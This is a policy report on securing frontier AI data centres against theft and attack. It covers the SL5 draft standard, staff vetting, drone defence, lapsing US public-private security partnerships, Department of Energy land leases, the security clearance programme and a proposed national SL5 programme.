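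The unbroken enclosure also complicates cooling. Signals can leak out wherever a pipe crosses it, so a second, independent cooling loop needs more protected openings. Engineers have to plan these before construction, when they may not yet know how much heat the next generation of chips will produce.

Emergencies bring in people without clearance. The draft requires a continuous escort for anyone below the top level of trust, including equipment suppliers. If applied too strictly, such a rule could keep out fire inspectors, as happened at Daejeon. However, the draft also repeats NIST's general rule on two-person approval, under which organisations should consider cases where staff must act immediately to protect the public.

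One solution is to erase the encryption keys from the machines before letting firefighters in. The weights on the disks would be unreadable without a copy of the keys, which the company could store elsewhere. Restarting would take longer, but nobody would have to risk lives to keep the weights secret.

These rules are less suited to drone attacks, because shielding that stops radio waves does little to stop an explosion. A near miss could crack the shielding and leave the servers running in a room no longer fit for secret work. The draft also allows chips to erase their data when they detect tampering, so a blast might trigger an erasure if the sensor is badly adjusted.

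Part of the Task Force's answer is that companies worried about sabotage as well as theft can choose a wider set of the intelligence room rules. It also expects the rules to need updating for AI data centres. At NIST's workshop, Luis Cosio of the Task Force was due to present "AI705", an overlay for this purpose. Its full title mentions secure work areas and stray signals, which suggests that spying is still the main concern.

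Some measures against spying and tampering would also help against armed attack. Soil and rock weaken radio signals as well as explosions, so burying a small site could protect it from spies and drones. Moving generators and cooling units behind a strong wall would make them harder to tamper with or hit. A standard could require operators to check how each security measure affects fire safety, cooling and repair before construction starts.

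### Who vets and who inspects

SL5 depends heavily on trusted staff, and private companies have limited means of checking them. The draft asks for a disclosure form modelled on the one used for American security clearances. Candidates for the two highest levels also have interviews, as do their referees. Staff repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. But a company can use only records it can legally see, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict its monitoring of employees.

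Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in a thousand works for a foreign intelligence service, and that a company's checks catch half of these spies. Among 500 people who pass, the chance that at least one is a spy is about 22%. If government records raised the catch rate to 90%, the chance would fall to about 5%.

The two-person rule makes up for much of the weakness of private vetting. With private checks alone, the chance of at least two spies among the 500 is about 2.6%, and they would still have to end up on the same shift. The Task Force likewise says two-person approval matters more because private vetting is limited. The 2.6% figure understates the risk if a foreign service places one employee who then recruits another.

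The Task Force leaves open whether private vetting can ever be enough. It suggests that companies may need classified contracts, an information-sharing arrangement, or a new law. Companies also cannot obtain some equipment without government help. The NSA certifies a stronger class of encryption device that only the government and its contractors can use, and a programme for trusted chip supply is open only to companies with government contracts.

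Inspection is another weak point. The SL5 draft has the company's chief security officer or site security manager approve each secure room, whereas the intelligence rules require a government official to do it. Someone whose employer has spent billions on a building may be reluctant to declare it unfit, and the Task Force itself asks whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

A RAND study outlines four ways to enforce AI security standards. A government could impose the standards on developers of high-risk models, or only on those that sell to federal agencies. An industry body could certify companies. Or companies could regulate themselves, with the government supplying standards, intelligence and technical help.

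Certification by an industry body might be the quickest improvement, since it needs no new law and brings in inspectors from outside the company. But those inspectors would lack the secret intelligence needed to judge whether a defence would stop a foreign state. A requirement tied to federal contracts could bring in government inspectors, but it would not cover developers willing to forgo them.

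### What isolation costs researchers

Isolation slows work that people now do in minutes. A researcher studying the inner workings of a model needs direct access to its weights, and often changes the program after seeing each result. In a Weight Enclave, every change would need testing and a digital signature before it could run. If that took a day, a researcher used to making twenty attempts a day could make only one.

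The SL5 draft would disrupt training across several sites more. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train a model together. They warn that attackers could intercept these connections, but do not propose banning them. The SL5 draft forbids direct network links between enclaves. As a speculative alternative, it suggests having couriers carry updates between sites once a day. A run that normally exchanged updates every ten seconds would go from 8,640 exchanges a day to one.

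Offices would change too. In its work on protecting research ideas, RAND warns that security measures could make remote work, travel and communication harder. A company that makes its researchers work in windowless rooms without phones may lose some of them to a less strict rival.

The Task Force replies that most experiments can run outside the enclaves, in confined parts of the isolated network, without full human review of the code. It has also asked for evidence on whether long-distance links can be made safe, and says that good evidence could change the rule. It is asking companies only to prepare for SL5, so that they can adopt it if they need to.

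The Task Force's best reply is that the standard is meant for a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose most valuable model earns more by doing research than by answering customers. Such a company could keep the model on an isolated network without giving up its main source of income.

The argument is weaker for a company that also sells access to its best model. The isolated network has no connection to customers, so the company would have to run another copy on ordinary servers, and a thief would target that copy instead. Each company decides which of its models need SL5 protection, and it may be reluctant to choose one that earns a lot of money. The SL5 rules make more sense for an unreleased model.

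### How far away SL5 is

Nobody has publicly identified a data centre that meets SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology states that current best practice falls short of it, on the page for a project it hosts, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The institute expects that AI will be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5, unless the current course changes. A government may have a secret site that comes close, but other operators could not learn from it or check it.

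The missing chip features are probably the hardest obstacle, since a company cannot build them itself or speed up their development much by spending more. RAND is more optimistic about sites that only run models, and urges interested organisations to start detailed design and prototyping now. A prototype would show, as a drawing cannot, how often such a site is out of service and how much useful work it can do.

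Operators who build before the rules are final have to guess what they will require. They can leave room for shielding, separate the cooling of different halls and ask chip makers for stronger protection in the next generation of chips. These choices add some cost now but keep it possible to reach SL5 later without demolishing the building.

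## The voluntary partnership between American data centres and federal agencies

No federal law sets a general security standard for commercial data centres in the United States. Owners decide how to protect their sites, and federal agencies offer warnings, advice and a place to meet. This arrangement depends on trust, on federal staff and on legal protections that expire unless the government renews them, and all three have weakened since early 2025.

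### Who does what

The federal government lists sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water and financial services. Each has a sector risk management agency, which helps companies identify threats, assess risks and respond to incidents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, does this job for nine sectors.

Data centres are not a critical infrastructure sector of their own. Montgomery (2026), a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told a House subcommittee on 29 April that they fall partly under the information technology sector and partly under communications. CISA is responsible for both sectors, but in this role it advises companies and cannot order them to improve their security.

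Companies warn each other through the Information Technology Information Sharing and Analysis Center (IT-ISAC), founded in 2000. Its members fund and govern it, and it takes no government money. Algeier (2026), its executive director, told the same hearing that members receive daily threat reports and more than 330 guides to the methods of known attackers. The centre counted 746 ransomware attacks on the IT sector in 2025, up from 300 the year before. It also has a special interest group for data centres. Electricity companies have a similar centre.

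A stranger photographing the gates is more likely a matter for the police or the FBI. Algeier told Bloomberg Government that the IT-ISAC's data centre members were in regular contact with the FBI's field office in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres.

Contracts set many of the security requirements that regulation sets elsewhere. A large cloud company can require its landlord to install biometric checkpoints, and can take its business away if the landlord refuses. But the customer writes those terms to protect its own property, and a smaller tenant may have to accept whatever security the building offers. Data centre companies may also have to disclose some security incidents under more than 50 state laws or federal financial rules, but those duties begin only after an incident has occurred.

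Local police usually provide the armed response to a break-in. The partnership does not set a response time, so each operator has to find out how long police take to arrive and design the site to delay intruders for at least that long. Officers also need to know in advance which door to use and which rooms contain dangerous equipment.

### The 2021 plot against an Amazon site

Tips and police work can uncover plots against data centres, such as one to bomb an Amazon facility in Ashburn, Virginia. According to the Justice Department, a member of the public contacted the FBI in January 2021 about alarming posts on a militia website. The FBI traced the posts to Seth Aaron Pendley, a Texan who later told an informant that he hoped to destroy about 70% of the internet.

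The informant introduced Pendley to an undercover FBI employee posing as an explosives dealer. In April the employee gave him harmless devices, and agents arrested him after he put them in his car. Pendley pleaded guilty and received a ten-year prison sentence.

The first tip came three months before the arrest, whereas a fence sensor gives guards a few minutes' warning at best. A tip can therefore be worth more than any barrier, and it costs the operator almost nothing.

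But Pendley made the FBI's job easier by discussing his plans with strangers and needing someone to supply the explosives. A foreign intelligence service would probably do neither, so the case is better evidence about amateurs, who are a real danger to American sites. The American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have used homemade explosives against generators and other outdoor equipment. It considers Americans more likely than foreign states to physically attack a domestic data centre.

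### Who may bring down a drone

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a data centre owner who shoots one down may be committing a federal crime. It is also illegal for a private company to jam a drone's signals. Even some detection equipment is legally risky, because reading the messages between a drone and its pilot may count as wiretapping. Cameras, radar and microphones raise fewer legal problems.

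For years Congress let only a few federal departments disable drones, and only for particular sites and events. In December 2025 the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defence law, extended this power to state and local police. Officers must first complete federal training and may use only approved equipment. The law covers threats to critical infrastructure, which probably includes many data centres because they belong to sectors already designated as critical. It does not extend the power to a company's own guards.

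The new authority helps only if trained officers are close by. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers three kilometres in three minutes. If guards spot it at that distance and the nearest trained officer is ten minutes away, the drone will arrive seven minutes before the officer. A police department could station a team at the site when the danger is high, but it would have to take those officers from other work. The company and the department would also need to agree on who pays.

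### The loss of protected meetings

From 2006, companies and agencies met under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Hogan Lovells' *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership* describes government councils of federal, state and local officials, and separate councils run by the companies in each sector. CIPAC was exempt from a law that normally opens advisers' meetings to the public, so an operator could describe a weakness without revealing it to potential attackers.

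CISA paused its work with industry in February 2025, and Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, abolished CIPAC the next month. Joint working groups stopped. A year later, Algeier told Congress that the industry councils had not met their agencies since. Some companies also became more guarded. The oil and gas industry stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until legal protection returned, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

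The department replaced CIPAC with the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI) on 1 July 2026, almost sixteen months after closing it. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* lists four types of council: one for the official sectors, one for problems that cross sectors, one for particular industries and one for regions. A regional council could bring together a data centre, its electricity supplier and the local police, which would otherwise belong to different groups.

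The biggest change is that CISA's director has the final say on membership under ANCHOR-CI, whereas industries chose their own representatives under CIPAC. The director can therefore assemble a group quickly in an emergency and include an important company that its industry left out. FDD argues that companies will be more willing to share secrets if they understand how CISA picks members, and recommends that CISA publish its criteria and let sectors nominate people. It is also concerned that the extra councils will duplicate existing meetings, which would burden a company with only two or three security specialists.

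A CyberScoop commentary that favours the new system notes that records from these councils remain subject to freedom of information requests even when the meetings are closed. Companies therefore also rely on other laws to protect what they hand over.

### A law that keeps running out

The most important of these for cyber threats is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 information-sharing law). It protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, and from competition law when they share it with rivals. When companies voluntarily give the government threat information, the law also exempts that information from freedom of information requests. Algeier told Congress that companies had built their internal rules around these protections.

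The law lapsed in September 2025. Congress revived it temporarily, first until January 2026 and then until 30 September. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, provides for a longer renewal and a report on the security of data centres and model weights, but companies cannot rely on it because a draft has no legal force.

A hypothetical case shows how much reporting can matter. Suppose that the same intruder breaks into ten data centres, and each has a 30% chance of noticing. If half of the operators who notice tell the government, each break-in has a 15% chance of producing a report. The chance that the government hears from at least one operator is

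1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%.

If the law lapses and only one operator in ten still reports what it notices, the chance falls to 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Companies could still lawfully report many things without the 2015 law, and some would. The example applies best to cautious companies whose lawyers must approve each report.

Several other parts of the partnership also have end dates:

| Arrangement | Status |
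|---|---|
| Protected joint meetings | CIPAC ended in March 2025; ANCHOR-CI began in July 2026 with an initial two-year term |
| 2015 information-sharing law | Lapsed in September 2025; temporarily revived, now until 11 December 2026 |
| Joint task force on technology supply chains | Expired in January 2026 |
| Compulsory security programme for chemical plants | Lapsed in July 2023 |

The HIPAA Journal's *ANCHOR-CI Framework Strengthens Partnerships and Information Sharing to Secure Critical Infrastructure* reports that the term is two years and that the secretary of homeland security can extend it. A data centre takes years to build and may operate for decades, so its owner cannot plan security around a promise that may last only a few months.

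### A smaller CISA

CISA has lost about a third of its staff under President Trump, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). Montgomery cited the agency's estimate of a 40% vacancy rate in key areas, and press reports that the division that works with industry had lost up to 95% of its staff.

The president's budget for 2027 proposed cutting CISA by a further $707 million, to just over $2 billion. It would take $58 million, or 65%, from the agency's work with outside partners. Congress had resisted part of an earlier cut, so CISA's final budget could be higher. Montgomery urged Congress to make CISA assess whether it has the staff and structure to meet its legal duties. Congress first demanded such an assessment in the defence law for 2021, but the Biden administration failed to complete it after three years of trying.

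Companies have already lost six free security assessments, which CISA ended in September (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). Tatyana Bolton, who leads an industry group for operational technology security, blamed "severe budget cuts". A large cloud company can hire its own assessors, but the small water utility that its data centre depends on for cooling may not be able to.

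CISA began a project to study this kind of dependence, including what data centres rely on and how their failure might spread to sectors such as health care. It planned to meet the IT-ISAC's data centre group, but a government shutdown in early 2026 sent the project's staff home, and the work had not resumed by the end of April.

No company can easily do this study alone. A hospital may know which software it uses but not which building runs it, and the cloud company may not know which of its customers' programs keep patients alive. In October 2025 a fault in a single Amazon cloud region disrupted banks, telephone companies and Delta Air Lines. Several of those firms might have discovered that they shared this weakness only when the region failed.

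Some problems predate the cuts. Algeier called CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its main forum for working with companies on cyber threats, "a missed opportunity". The collaborative sent useful alerts but had not brought the IT-ISAC into any work with other sectors. Ten industry centres wrote their own joint warning about Iranian hackers, using only public information. In 2021, federal auditors found that CISA had never assessed whether its help for the communications sector was effective. According to Montgomery, it still had not done so as of April 2026.

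A 2012 study by the IT industry's council suggested that, to make such partnerships work, agencies should involve companies before drafting begins, share the leadership of projects and give companies as much time as officials to review drafts. Algeier said the Department of Homeland Security had promised to adopt these practices but never fully did. They cost little, but they require officials to give up some control.

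CISA is now trying to rebuild. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a year-long review of its services. In November the Senate scheduled a hearing for Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee for director and the head of information security at the software company Palantir. By then the agency had been without a confirmed director for about 22 months.

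### What compulsion looked like at chemical plants

CISA has run a compulsory programme before. From 2007 the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards covered plants, warehouses and other sites with chemicals that terrorists might steal or release. Owners had to report holding more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals. The government then judged how dangerous an attack or theft would be and sorted the high-risk sites, eventually about 3,200 of them, into four tiers.

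Each high-risk site needed a security plan that met up to 18 performance standards in areas such as the perimeter, deliveries, computer systems and staff vetting. Sites in the top tier had to meet the strictest versions. The standards described results, so owners could choose how to meet them, for example with guards or stronger doors. Inspectors visited before approving a plan and returned later to check that the owner had carried it out. The government could fine or close a site that refused to comply.

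Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. The House had voted overwhelmingly to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the bill without a full debate. Compulsory inspections stopped at once, and owners no longer had to report new stocks of dangerous chemicals. CISA could still offer voluntary advice, but it could no longer check workers' names against the government's terrorist watchlist.

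CISA had been doing about 160 inspections a month, enough to visit each high-risk site roughly every 20 months. More than a third of these inspections found at least one security gap. At those rates, the first year without the programme meant about 1,900 missed inspections and more than 600 sites with gaps that an inspector would have found. Some owners would have noticed the problems themselves, but the share of inspections that found gaps suggests that even companies expecting an inspector often miss something.

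A similar programme for data centres could put a site that holds a leading model in the top tier and leave most ordinary server halls out. These tiers would be harder to maintain than those for chemical plants, because 50 tonnes of chlorine has to be physically delivered, while a developer can copy a valuable model into a data centre overnight and the landlord might not know it is there. Developers would therefore have to report where their models are, and CISA would have to recruit inspectors who understand both physical security and AI clusters while its budget shrinks.

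### A sector for data centres, or for AI

Several groups want the government to start by giving data centres or AI their own critical infrastructure sector, as Britain has done for data centres. Andy Ogles, who chaired the April hearing, said current arrangements did not make clear which agency should lead if someone attacked a data centre.

Robert Mayer of USTelecom, an association of telecoms companies, saw a benefit in giving data centres their own council, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. Montgomery preferred a single sector for data centres and cloud companies, since the same firms often own both. Samuel Visner, who chairs the space industry's information-sharing centre, agreed that data centres needed protection as critical infrastructure. Algeier took no position on a new sector but pointed out that data centres were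 already part of existing discussions.

The American Security Project wants AI data centres to become the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge. The sector would include only the largest sites, using the threshold in a 2025 presidential order on building permits, which covers projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI. The group also wants a permanent body to connect the agencies responsible for water, energy, communications and data centres, run joint exercises, and map how these sectors depend on each other.

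In *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, proposes a much broader sector that includes AI developers and their models, data centres, chip makers and the services that deliver AI to customers. ARI argues that a fault in one widely used model could spread to everything built on it, even if every building is secure.

Neither boundary fits all the known dangers. The Amazon sites that Iran hit were general cloud data centres, which a sector for large AI sites might exclude even though their loss harmed banks. ARI's version would cover a poisoned model as well as a burned building, but its companies would have less in common, and a chip factory and a chatbot service, for example, have little reason to share a guard plan.

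ARI applies four tests that CISA has proposed for a new sector:

- The organisations in it perform a common function.
- Their disruption would do debilitating harm to the country.
- Existing rules and bodies do not manage the risk adequately.
- The sector would gain from official coordination.

The case is strongest on the fourth test, since even CISA had to arrange special meetings to learn what data centres depend on. A site that supports hospitals and banks passes the second test more easily than one that only trains future models. Losing a training site might cost its owner billions of dollars without interrupting the services the public uses.

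Supporters and sceptics disagree most about the third test. In 2024 the Biden administration declined to create a sector for space, partly because space systems were already part of many other sectors, as data centres are. ARI replies that no existing agency has authority over AI's risks on the necessary scale, and that dangers such as stolen weights and poisoned training data have no equivalent elsewhere. This argument is stronger for models than for buildings, because several agencies are already familiar with fires and power cuts.

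Former officials foresee problems with making AI a critical infrastructure sector. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure at the Department of Homeland Security, expected agencies to fight over who would lead, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. The Commerce and Treasury departments already have prominent roles in AI policy. Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's risk management centre, thought the government would eventually designate AI companies and data centre operators as critical infrastructure. But he warned against simply adding another sector to the existing sixteen, which he described as "all over the place" in how they function.

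Companies also worry that designation will lead to regulation. Mayer complained of overlapping federal rules on technology supply chains and asked Congress to align existing powers before adding more. Montgomery argued, in the case of space, that designation organises the government and does not regulate the industry. But ARI and the American Security Project want security baselines to accompany designation, and ARI wants them to be enforceable. A company that opposes binding rules therefore has some reason to resist designation.

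CISA's view is harder to establish. In its October strategic plan, the agency promises guidance on suppliers and other outside dependencies but mentions AI only briefly, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*. The agency's opinion may not settle the matter, since the White House declined to create a sector for space even though CISA supported one in 2021.

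### What designation would change

The president could create a sector for data centres by memorandum, without waiting for Congress. Data centres would gain a lead agency whose job included understanding them, and a council that could discuss cooling and fire protection without competing for time with software companies. National risk plans would include them. ARI also wants the government to identify the sector's most important companies and ask intelligence agencies to assess the threats to them.

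Hayden noted that CISA's director can already use ANCHOR-CI to add individual companies to existing sectors and call urgent meetings. A data centre council could begin that way within weeks. If it worked well, it would strengthen the case for a full data centre sector. A memorandum would be unlikely to bring in companies that stayed away from the council.

A separate sector for data centres might change incident reporting less than supporters expect. A 2022 law requires important companies to report serious cyber incidents, but only once CISA finishes the rules. The April 2024 draft would already cover most larger companies in the sixteen sectors, probably including the biggest data centre operators. In May 2026, CISA (2026) was still arranging public meetings about the draft's scope. A separate sector could bring rules better suited to data centres, and the American Security Project wants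 reporting for each facility. The IT-ISAC fears that broad rules would send CISA more reports than it can read.

Designation alone would not give CISA the power to inspect a private data centre, require background checks or set a minimum thickness for walls. ARI also asks Congress to act because the executive needs more authority to set security baselines. A memorandum would not provide funding either. Hayden described free services available to designated industries, but CISA is cutting such services for the industries it already covers.

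Designation would also leave the local work undone, because it would not bring the police any closer. Without waiting for the federal government, the operator could hire guards, strengthen a door or invite the police commander to walk through the building.

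## AI data centres on federal land and under government clearance

CISA can advise the owner of a data centre but cannot tell it what to build. The federal government has more control when it owns the land or when a company wants to handle classified information. The Department of Energy is offering land at old nuclear sites to companies that will build and run AI data centres there. Under the much older National Industrial Security Program, companies accept government vetting and inspection in return for access to classified information. Leasing federal land does not by itself subject a data centre to these inspections.

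### Who is building at the nuclear sites

In July 2025 the Department of Energy picked four sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It wanted companies to build quickly, with their own money and new sources of power. By the end of August 2026 the four projects had reached very different stages.

| Site | Company chosen | Progress |
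|---|---|---|
| Paducah | Brookfield for the data centre, NextEra for power | Chosen in July 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River | Amentum | Chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Oak Ridge | None | Department turned down all proposals for the time being |
| Idaho | Unclear | Department planned to choose by 19 December 2025 |

The largest site is Paducah, where Brookfield, an investment group, is to develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus at a disused uranium enrichment plant, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Private investors are to provide more than $100 billion. Paducah American Energy Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that Brookfield expects to host leading AI companies. These companies would then be customers of an operator that itself rents the land. The document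 sets out who will provide finance, construction, electricity and community support, but not who will be responsible for security.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, is the landlord at Savannah River. It chose Amentum, a government contractor, to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data centre with its own power supply. NNSA (2026) cautioned that the selection was not a final award and that any agreement still had to pass security evaluations.

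The department invited proposals for 245 acres at Oak Ridge and received some before its December 2025 deadline. In August a spokesman said the department was turning them down for now to concentrate on leases at Paducah and Portsmouth, Ohio, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. Bidders had prepared their proposals at their own expense.

### What the department asks of its tenants

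The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) for Oak Ridge has not led to a lease, but it sets out detailed security terms. Bidders had to submit a plan for dealing with cyber, physical and supply chain risks. Officials would refine the plan with the winner, review the site's security throughout the lease and order changes if they found a problem. They could end the lease if the tenant failed to bring a serious risk under control.

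The rules on ownership were more specific. Bidders had to be American companies under majority American ownership and control, and each would be reviewed for foreign influence, with no right of appeal. Tenants would have 15 business days to report a change in foreign ownership. Leases might also require tenants to give notice before installing certain equipment from "a foreign country of concern", a legal category that includes China. Brookfield's parent company is based in Toronto, so if Paducah has the same ownership rule, an American-controlled company would presumably have to hold the lease.

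The security plan carried little weight in choosing a winner. It was one of 17 parts of the project plan, which was among the two least important of five factors. The most important were the return to the government and the bidder's finances, so a bidder offering more rent could beat one offering stronger security. Officials could ask for better security afterwards, but by then the winner would have set its budget. Under the request, the final security plan would follow "existing standards", but nobody had finished a security standard for AI data centres.

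A data centre on federal land does not necessarily get federal guards. Both Oak Ridge plots are open to public roads, and one is next to a museum with daily visitors. The tenant would pay for any fence the department thought necessary, and probably for its own guards. Savannah River is more protected because staff and visitors need badges to enter, but according to a summary of NNSA's *Request for Proposals*, people working in the tenant's buildings would not need security clearances.

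The main physical advantage of such land may be space, but the amount varies greatly. The larger piece of the Oak Ridge laboratory plot covers 73 acres. If it were square, a building in the middle would be about 270 metres from the boundary, which a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers in 16 seconds. At the Idaho site, officials had identified nearly 44,000 acres for possible leasing, according to Exchange Monitor. The same drone would take almost seven minutes to reach the middle of a single square of that size. A tenant's guards would have that time to respond only if the department kept the surrounding land empty and let the tenant put sensors on it.

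Tenants also have to arrange their own utilities. At Idaho the department offered no electricity from its own network, no water rights and no fibre connection, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. Paducah should depend less on distant power stations, since NextEra plans two gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries at or near the campus. The data centre is expected to recirculate its cooling water, so a cut water pipe would be less urgent than at a site that evaporates it, though the gas plant would still need a regular supply of water.

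### From sponsorship to inspection

A company with one of these leases must still join the National Industrial Security Program before its data centre can hold secret information. The program dates from 1993 and covers more than 12,000 sites, from aircraft factories to small software firms. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs it for the Defense Department and many other agencies. One result is Amazon's Secret Region, a part of its cloud that opened in 2017 for data classified up to secret and has no connection to the public internet.

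A company goes through six steps:

1. An agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors the company. A company cannot sponsor itself, and the sponsor must show that it needs classified information for a particular job. Amazon entered this business through a contract to build a cloud for the CIA, worth about $600 million, which it won in 2013.
2. The company seeks a facility clearance. It signs a security agreement with the government and appoints people to manage security and watch for insider threats. They and the most senior manager need personal clearances.
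3. Officials examine foreign ownership, control and influence. The company declares its foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income. A foreign-owned company can still qualify, for example by handing control of the secret work to a board of cleared Americans.
4. Staff who need access apply for their own clearances. They disclose foreign contacts, debts and past drug use, and investigators check their answers. Automated checks of official records continue after approval. In a secret cloud, the technician who replaces a disk may need a clearance as much as the engineer who writes the software.
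5. The government approves the rooms and the computer systems separately, since a strong door does not make a badly configured server safe. For a cloud that holds the armed forces' secret data, the Defense Information Systems Agency checks the system against a set of requirements called Impact Level 6. Each customer agency then approves the programs it runs there.
6. Inspectors come back. Between visits the company inspects itself every year, and it must report hacking, suspicious approaches to staff and changes of ownership. A company that fails badly can lose its clearance, and with it the classified work.

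The government sets the standard and inspects, while the company builds the cloud and recovers its costs through fees. This arrangement can work at the scale AI needs. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to invest up to $50 billion in computing for US government agencies, which would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its top-secret, secret and less sensitive government cloud regions.

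The programme exists to protect the government's information, but model weights usually belong to a company. If a developer installs a model in a secret region, cleared staff look after that copy but not the copies on the developer's commercial servers. A developer with a valuable unreleased model and no classified contract has nobody to sponsor it.

### Delays and breaches

Security clearances take a long time to obtain. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the clearance process on its list of high-risk programmes in 2018. In 2024 a top-secret case still took about eight months on average. A data centre with 200 cleared staff and 15% annual turnover has to replace 30 people a year. If each replacement waits eight months, about 20 posts will be empty at any time. The operator can hire in advance and give recruits unclassified work while they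 wait, but it has to pay them during that time.

Vetting also misses some insiders. Edward Snowden had a top-secret clearance and worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton when he copied secret NSA files in 2013. In 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another Booz Allen contractor, who had been taking secret material home for two decades. Investigators seized about 50 terabytes of data from him, as much as fifty one-terabyte models, although much of it may not have been classified. Two-person rules and limits on copying would have made both thefts harder.

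Cleared companies also have ordinary networks, where hackers can find valuable material. In 2018 Chinese government hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data, including plans for a submarine-launched missile, that a US Navy contractor had kept on an unclassified network. An AI developer could make the same mistake by guarding the weights in a secret region while discussing its training methods on the office chat system.

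A security clearance does not prove that someone has the technical skill to do the job. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft engineers in China were helping to maintain Defense Department cloud systems that held sensitive but unclassified data. Cleared Americans known as "digital escorts" entered the engineers' commands, but some escorts lacked the skill to recognise a harmful one. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work soon after the report.

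### What the government has promised AI developers

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, called for data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies that could withstand attacks by the most determined and capable states. The plan asked the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST to work with industry to write standards for these centres. It also recommended that agencies make more use of classified computing. NIST's July 2026 draft covers commercial sites and has no requirements that strict.

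Those standards would not automatically cover the commercial sites where companies train their best models. The plan was looser about these sites, recommending that agencies work with leading developers to protect their inventions from hackers and insiders.

The NSA already shares intelligence and non-binding advice with industry through the AI Security Center it set up in 2023. In 2024 it published voluntary guidance with CISA and foreign partners on deploying AI systems safely.

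Security requirements are harder to ignore when they are part of a contract. The defence law for 2026 requires the Defense Department to write a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys, which is meant to cover model weights as well as software. Developers that want military customers might then have to improve security at their own sites, though those that sell only to the public would not.

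### A national programme for SL5

Sella Nevo, an author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, has proposed a much larger role for government. In an essay for IFP, a think tank, Nevo calls for a two- to three-year programme to make SL5 possible, led by the White House. It would have five areas of work:

| Area | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Software | The NSA and CISA give companies better ways to audit their code; DARPA develops tools to rewrite insecure programs and prove others correct |
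| Hardware | Agencies release some of their anti-tamper technology; the Commerce Department traces where parts come from; the government considers a reserve of critical components |
| Staff | CISA and DCSA design background checks for AI companies; key employees may get special protection |
| Buildings | The Defense or Energy Department builds small prototypes, then full-sized SL5 data centres |
| Joint operations | The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA test defences every quarter with realistic attacks; intelligence agencies warn companies of threats |

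The quarterly tests would be hard for a company to buy elsewhere, because a commercial tester cannot legally copy everything a foreign intelligence service does. Government teams would use unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and borrowed employee passwords, and companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

Nevo's plan for buildings differs most from the Energy Department's leases. The government would own the full-sized sites, and private partners would help run them, as at the national laboratories. The prototypes would run finished models but not train large new ones. They could host sensitive government work and, in an emergency, house a model whose dangers were discovered only after training.

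Nevo expects the full-sized sites to cost tens of billions of dollars. Paducah's investors expect to spend over $100 billion on 1.8 gigawatts, including the power supply. At that rate, $30 billion would pay for about half a gigawatt, before the cost of any extra security. The programme also assigns several tasks to CISA, even though the agency has lost staff.

The two efforts could help each other. The department has land, private money and companies ready to build, but Oak Ridge's request ranked security low among its priorities. A prototype at Paducah or Savannah River could use some of the same power and water, and its designers could share lessons before the larger buildings were complete. The department would have to act soon, because Paducah American Energy Hub described technical studies as already under way in July.

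### Citizenship, speed and dependence

Clearance rules would exclude many of the people who build AI. With rare, limited exceptions, only US citizens can get a clearance. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 only 37% of top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in the United States. Some of the rest have since become citizens, but a developer that gave only cleared staff access to its best model could lose much of its research team, perhaps to a foreign rival.

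The damage would be smaller if the government required clearances only for people who can access the weights or the machines. A site that runs finished models needs guards, technicians and a few administrators, and a company could recruit most of them from among citizens. Foreign researchers could design experiments outside the site and receive the results after a check, unless their work needs direct access to the weights, as some safety research does.

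Like the SL5 Task Force, IFP responds to the worry that security will slow research by asking only for preparation now. That is reasonable for chips and buildings but works less well for habits, because engineers who have never worked under SL5 rules will make mistakes in their first months, when the model is most worth stealing.

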